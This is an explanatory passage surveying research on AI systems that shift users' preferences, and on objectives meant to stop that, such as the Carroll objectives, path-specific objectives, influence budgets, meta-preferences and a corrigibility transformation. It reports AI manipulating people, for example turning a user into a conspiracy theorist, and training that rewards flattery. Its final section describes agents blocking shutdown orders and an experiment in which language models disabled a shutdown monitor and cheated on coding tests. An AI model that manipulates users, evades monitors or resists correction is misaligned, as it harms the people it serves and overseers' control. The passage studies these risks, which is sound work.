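*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people want. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned topics to some groups and let others talk about anything. Participants also said, for a series of scenarios, whether they would turn to an AI and whether they would turn to a human. The paper reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Because all nine groups in the main design used ChatGPT, the study can isolate the effects of topic and of text or voice better than the effect of using a chatbot at all.

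A lasting change in behaviour can also have more than one explanation, as with Alice's refusal of the hotel. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which only some patients had access to a chatbot. Those patients at first received fewer prescriptions than the others. That difference had disappeared by their later visits, but an effect on diagnostic tests remained. One explanation in the paper is that the chatbot durably changed what patients wanted and asked for. Another is that they kept using other AI tools, in which case their circumstances had changed but their preferences may have stayed the same.

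Persuasion trials compare the average opinion in two groups, so they don't measure whether people's views are converging. An average can move while opinions spread out, draw together or stay equally far apart. To detect something like mode collapse, researchers would have to compare how much views vary within each group. Trials of chatbots also can't establish how recommender systems affect people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause undesirable preference changes in practice.

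### Whether people become more predictable

No known study directly measures whether a real recommender or chatbot makes people more predictable, although one may exist. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues comes closest to Russell's claim, but the researchers decided in advance which preferences would go with predictable choices. The news recommender's accuracy rose as its readers shifted. But the second layer of training can also make a recommender better at ordinary learning, so the rise doesn't show how much easier the readers became to predict.

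Researchers have ways to measure predictability, though *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says that little work exists on it in recommender systems. That paper describes a study of shopping records in which people's visits to shops were hard to predict in the short run but highly regular in the long run. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate the best accuracy that any algorithm could reach on a given set of user histories. Both papers treat predictability as a property of the data and do not examine whether the recommender produced it.

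Researchers could use the same measure, entropy, to test Russell's claim. A user who chooses politics or sport with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit per choice. If she comes to choose politics 90% of the time, it falls to 0.47 bits. Researchers could randomly assign people to a recommender or a random feed for several months, then show both groups the same content and compare the entropy of their choices. The test needs shared content because a recommender can make clicks predictable just by limiting what is on the page. It also needs a control group, since people who are still discovering what they like may become more consistent without any influence.

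The result of such a test could be the opposite of what Russell expects. Suppose Alice has always chosen large hotels, so her choices have zero entropy, and a chatbot persuades her that guesthouses are just as good. If she now picks each half the time, the chatbot has changed what she wants and made her choices as hard to predict as a coin toss.

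## Which preferences to serve and how much influence to allow

Designers who worry that an AI will change what people want can give it a different objective, limit how much it may change their preferences, or make sure that people can correct it afterwards. For uncertainty about preferences to keep an AI answerable to people, a remedy must remove the AI's incentive to influence those preferences while leaving it a reason to keep learning what people want now. These goals conflict because an AI that ignores Alice's later opinions has less to gain by changing them, but also has no reason to find out what they are.

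### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change a person's reward function. In the table, θ₀ is her preference parameter at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Each sum runs over all steps, and the AI maximises its expected value.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Main failure | Does the AI need to know what she wants now? |
|---|---|---|---|
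| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ | Rewards turning people into higher raters | Yes |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H | Lets the AI shape the person who judges it | Only to predict what she will want at the end |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀ | Locks in early preferences and can still change people | No |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R_θ | Can still change people, and ignores improvements the AI could help them make | Only as evidence of what she would have wanted |
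| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ, provided her preferences evolve exactly as under inaction | Often permits only inaction | Yes |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ for the current step only | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the AI can do | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ* for one chosen θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* | No |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: a policy that every possible R_θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Often permits only inaction | No, but it needs every θ she could come to have |

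Final reward gives the AI even more freedom to influence Bob than real-time reward does. An AI maximising real-time reward gains from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Under final reward, one step is enough, because the altered Bob afterwards rates what the AI did at 100, while natural Bob would have rated inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles final reward, since people rate a chatbot's response after it has affected them. That could explain why such training sometimes rewards flattery or hiding information.

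Constrained real-time reward directly rules out influence, but almost anything useful changes people a little. In all five of the paper's main worked examples, the best policy under this objective is the one that counts as doing nothing.

Privileged reward works well if designers pick the right θ*. One candidate comes from Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that state to give the ratings.

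### Serving the preferences people started with

An AI that optimizes for initial reward judges everything by what Alice wanted at the start, so it can't raise its score by changing how she rates things later.

An AI that serves people's early preferences holds them to those preferences, a problem Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then loses interest by chance, it will turn him back into a believer. Learning his reward function again every few months may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

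Carroll and colleagues describe how lock-in might work in a cooking game. A player likes either putting onions in pots or delivering finished soups, and doing either job makes her like it more. Suppose she starts by liking only deliveries. A robot that maximises initial reward would stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would raise the team's score, because she might come to like it. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until she handled onions. Each soup takes three onions and only one delivery, so a player who likes onions earns the robot more reward.

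An AI that maximises initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could get him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An AI that maximises initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him at it, because it counts only the ratings of the ambitious Derek, who rates that life highly, and ignores those of the unhappy Derek, who rates it at −10 per step.

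Optimizing real-time reward leaves Derek alone but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Optimizing initial reward makes Derek miserable, though it leaves natural Bob alone. Optimizing final reward has bad results for both. For Derek, the policy that maximizes final reward keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he regains his ambition and looks back on his years of poetry with approval.

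Optimizing the initial reward also removes the uncertainty that preference drift was supposed to create. Alice's θ₀ is a single fixed value, as in the original assistance game, so Rob can eventually learn it. He then has no more reason to defer to her than he would if her preferences never changed.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without deciding in advance which kinds are legitimate. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

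expected Σ R_θ under π ≥ expected Σ R_θ under inaction, for every θ the person could come to have

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one of her reward functions and at least as good by all the rest.

For Bob, only inaction passes the test. Natural Bob rates three steps of inaction at 30, but his rating falls to −80 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories even once, whatever the altered Bob thinks. Inaction is also the only option that passes whenever one of a person's possible reward functions ranks it strictly above everything else. This is why Diana's AI trainer can't nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana ranks inaction highest, although energised Diana would be glad of the nudge.

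The veto also extends to selves who would exist only if the AI had manipulated the person. Suppose the AI could show Bob a good rebuttal of the conspiracy theories, which natural Bob would welcome and altered Bob would hate. ParetoUD forbids showing it because the AI could alter Bob, even if it never has and never will.

Under ParetoUD, the AI has to act when every reward function agrees that acting is better, so *Constructive Alignment* goes slightly too far when it argues that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial because inaction always passes the test. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This is the best policy under ParetoUD, and all his possible selves accept it, but their agreement doesn't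 settle whether frightening him was a good way to help. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether the policy is acceptable.

When doing nothing is the only option that passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a system that sells its users' attention, but it would also rule out Diana's trainer.

### What people would have wanted without the AI

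Natural-shifts reward avoids locking people in by following the preferences they would have had if the AI had done nothing. The simulated recommender that was penalized for shifting its users' preferences relied partly on the same idea. Natural-shifts reward would leave natural Bob alone, but it would still make Derek a poet, because he would have kept that ambition without the AI.

It also changes what the AI is uncertain about. Once Rob has started booking hotels for Alice, nobody can observe what she would have wanted without him. The following calculation, which is not a published result, uses the drift model to illustrate roughly how quickly he loses track of those preferences.

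Suppose Rob knows exactly what Alice wants on the day he starts. From then on, her preference changes between trips for two independent reasons: ordinary drift, with variance q, and side effects of Rob's own behaviour that he can't predict, with variance w. On every trip he observes her current preference perfectly, but he sees only the total change. His best guess is that drift caused a share q/(q + w) of it, and after n trips the variance of his estimate of what she would have wanted is

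n × qw / (q + w)

With q = 1, and units of ten points as before, the results are as follows.

| Variance of Rob's side effects (w) | Share of each change he attributes to drift | Typical error after 10 trips | Typical error after 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 14 points | 45 points |
| 1 | 50% | 22 points | 71 points |
| 4 | 20% | 28 points | 89 points |

Rob's uncertainty now grows without limit, even though he can see exactly what Alice wants today. But asking her to approve a booking won't reduce this uncertainty, because her answer tells him only what he has already observed. If nothing else can reduce it, Rob can average over the possibilities, as Russell noted, and act on the result.

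Alice's orders also count for less the more Rob has affected her. If she suddenly likes large hotels 20 points less and w is 4, Rob concludes that she would have liked them only 4 points less without him. This discounting is sensible when the altered Bob demands more conspiracy theories, but it is worrying when Alice is trying to stop an assistant that has changed her in ways she dislikes, because the assistant can attribute her objection to its own influence.

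It could also help Rob to look at similar travellers who have no assistant, or to ask Alice why she thinks her tastes have changed. What she told him before he started is free of his influence, but it goes out of date at the rate q. An objective of this kind can therefore keep an AI uncertain for as long as it operates without giving it much reason to obey the person in front of it.

### Removing the motive but not the change

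Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training an AI so that it gains nothing by changing people but still responds when they change. They call a part of the world, such as people's preferences or political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want it to be like and an AI could easily do harm by manipulating it. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that don't run through the delicate part. The AI calculates these effects as though the delicate part developed the way it would after some default action.

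Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values each route as though the person will stay put, so it sees no benefit in pushing them and takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, even if the agent knocked them in by accident, it takes the short route.

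In the same way, Rob would value each plan as though Alice's preferences would develop without his help from today on. He gains nothing by changing them, and he has to keep learning them because each new decision starts from what she wants at the time. This comes closer to passing both tests than any of the eight objectives. It also avoids some of the growing uncertainty in the table above, since Rob no longer has to reconstruct what she would have wanted if he had never existed.

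A drawback of the fresh start is that the AI takes its past influence as given. If something turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the AI will serve his current preferences by showing him more conspiracy theories, which will keep him that way, even though it has no incentive to change him. Similarly, it would encourage Derek to write because the ambitious Derek values poetry, and this would make him miserable as a side effect.

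Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They tested it in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the change in readers' preferences and left the recommender about as accurate as before. But it couldn't stop the change, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove that a system is stable.

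Designers also have to estimate how preferences would develop after the default action. Experiments alone can't establish this beyond a single step, so designers need extra assumptions or a simulation they trust.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence is unavoidable and sets limits on it. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it estimates from what she does and says, subject to several constraints. One of them, bounded influence, compares her preferences under the AI's policy with her preferences under a baseline policy:

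gap at step t = distance between her expected θₜ under the AI's policy and under the baseline

The sum of the gaps over the whole period can't exceed an influence budget, B, and no single gap can exceed a step limit, δ_max.

Suppose B is 20 and Rob introduces Alice to guesthouses, which permanently raises her liking for them by 2 units. The gap is then 2 on every trip, so ten trips use up the whole budget. A lasting lesson therefore uses far more of the budget than a brief manipulation, even one that gets her to sell her house. As written, the step limit caps the gap itself, although the paper presents it as a limit on speed. Her preferences can change quickly within the cap but can never move beyond it, even slowly.

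The constraint also fails to limit steering that makes people predictable. It compares expected preferences, and in the drift model Alice's expected θ stays constant whether q is 1 or 0.1. Rob could therefore cut her drift by 90% without creating a gap in expected preferences. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of all the paths her preferences could take. Designers could correct the budget by measuring distance in the same way.

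How much influence an AI is judged to have also depends heavily on the baseline. The paper suggests minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education. Suppose a human tutor would raise a pupil's interest in mathematics by 3 units over a year, and that without a tutor it would stay the same. An AI tutor that also raises it by 3 differs from the minimal-intervention baseline by 3 and from the human-tutor baseline by 0. An AI tutor that leaves the pupil's interest unchanged differs from the human-tutor baseline by 3, so under that baseline doing nothing counts as influence. The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already developing badly, for example through addiction.

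Two of the other constraints apply to Bob's case. Reflective endorsement requires that the person approve of what happened, judged by her final preferences. The altered Bob would approve, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not be expected to worsen factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would protect Bob but still allow Diana's trainer to nudge her to exercise, since the nudge needn't mislead her. The DR-MDP can't tell these two cases apart. Doing so requires judging which beliefs are false, and the paper advises caution where the evidence is thin.

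A budget limits how much Rob can influence Alice but doesn't remove any incentive he has to do so. If he gains by changing her, he will use the budget where it gains him most, though he still has to learn what she wants now. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of distance, limits and baseline to later work, so we don't know how well the scheme would protect anyone.

### Preferences about preferences

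Someone may dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. If a recommender gradually gives her a taste for them, she is grateful for the influence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that methods based only on cause and effect, including path-specific objectives and penalties for shifting users' preferences, can't distinguish this change from an unwelcome one. They say a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences.

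People may also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to lose her taste for fast food by reading about nutrition but object to losing it because an app made her ashamed. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred that she is a fan of 1970s musicals and she disagrees, it could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

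An AI has more reason to ask about meta-preferences than about ordinary preferences. A guilty pleasure produces the same clicks as one Alice doesn't feel guilty about, so Rob could watch her for years without learning which of her habits she would like to lose. He can find out by asking her. Ashton and Franklin also say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, and if they are right, he wouldn't need to ask often.

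Consent requires good forecasts of how people would change, but those in the simulated recommender were reliable only for ranking policies. An AI with an incentive to influence people could also start by changing their meta-preferences. If Rob first persuades Alice that she ought to be the kind of person who likes expensive hotels, she will consent to the influence that follows. Ashton and Franklin recognise this risk and say that nobody knows how easy it would be to change meta-preferences.

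### When influence is the purpose

Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A mathematics teacher has taught little if pupils leave with the same interests and beliefs they came with, and a therapist hasn't helped a client whose fears are unchanged. A therapy chatbot that served its user's initial preferences would encourage whatever unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed when he signed up.

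*Constructive Alignment* adds that societies deliberately shape preferences in many areas, including moral education and the treatment of addiction. It also reports from earlier work that students' preferences about their education can rest on mistaken theories and change when those theories are corrected. An AI required to preserve the students' preferences would therefore have to leave the mistaken theories in place.

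The case for influence is strongest when someone asks for it in advance and knows what it involves. Derek would have asked for help in becoming a poet, but like the people Paul describes who are deciding whether to have a child, he couldn't fully know beforehand what he was agreeing to. Relying only on the later self's judgment would be no better, because Bob is satisfied after being altered.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone whose values change should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. An AI could apply this idea by giving natural Bob's reward function a fixed weight of *w* and the altered Bob's a weight of 1 − *w*. Showing conspiracy theories is then worth −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*) per step, and doing nothing is worth 10*w* − 100(1 − *w*). Doing nothing is better if *w* is above about 65%, however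 far ahead the AI plans.

With fixed weights, the AI can't improve its score by changing which Bob does the rating. But the calculation relies on the disputed assumption that ratings from the two Bobs are comparable, and it doesn't settle who sets the weights. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the threshold for leaving her alone is also 65%. She might give her tired self a weight of 30% and welcome the nudges, while Bob might give his natural self 90%. The AI could then treat them differently, as most people think it should, provided it asks each of them before it can influence their answers.

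### Accepting correction without uncertainty

Any of these choices could turn out to be wrong, so people need to be able to change an AI's objective later. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to make an AI accept such changes. Unlike the argument from the off-switch game, this method doesn't depend on the AI being uncertain about anyone's preferences, and it applies to almost any goal, including a mistaken one that the AI is certain about.

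Hudson's example is an agent heading for a target along a route where it may receive an order to shut down. It can take a detour first to press a button that blocks such orders. The method has two parts. The designers give the agent the ability to refuse orders at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. They then reward each action by what it would have been worth if the agent had refused, whether or not it does, and add a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

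reward = (value of the action if the agent refuses updates) + (δ if it accepts them)

Some made-up values show the effect.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse orders | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept orders | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Go straight there, accept orders | 6 | 10 + δ |

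The agent does best by going straight there both before and after the transformation, but its best response to an order changes from refusing to accepting. Unlike the reward for shutting down that Carey tried, the bonus is for being willing to accept an order, even if none arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal leads to the same behaviour as the original until somebody sends an update. The proof needs several assumptions:

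- The original goal must not place any value on the AI keeping that goal.
- The same action must have the same consequences whatever goal the AI has, which could fail if people treat an AI differently once they know its goal.
- The AI must care only about the reward for its current choice, which it receives before it acts.
- Every other way of blocking updates must cost the AI at least something, because the method doesn't discourage free ones.

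The AI also has to predict accurately what each action would be worth if it refused. The protection covers only updates sent through channels the designers have designated.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intent to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time but still tried to cheat about as often, in roughly nine cases out of ten. The experiment shows that a model can follow instructions to accept correction while behaving badly in other ways, but not that a model trained on such a goal would keep to it.

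The transformation preserves the original goal's incentives, including any incentive to influence people's preferences. If that goal is real-time reward, the AI still gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It won't take extra steps to stop him from sending a correction, but once changed, Bob doesn't want to send one. The method also gives the AI no new reason to learn what he now wants. A correction therefore depends on someone noticing that the objective is wrong, which is more likely if at least one person who can send corrections is outside the AI's influence. Hudson leaves it to developers, regulators and oversight bodies to decide who that should be.
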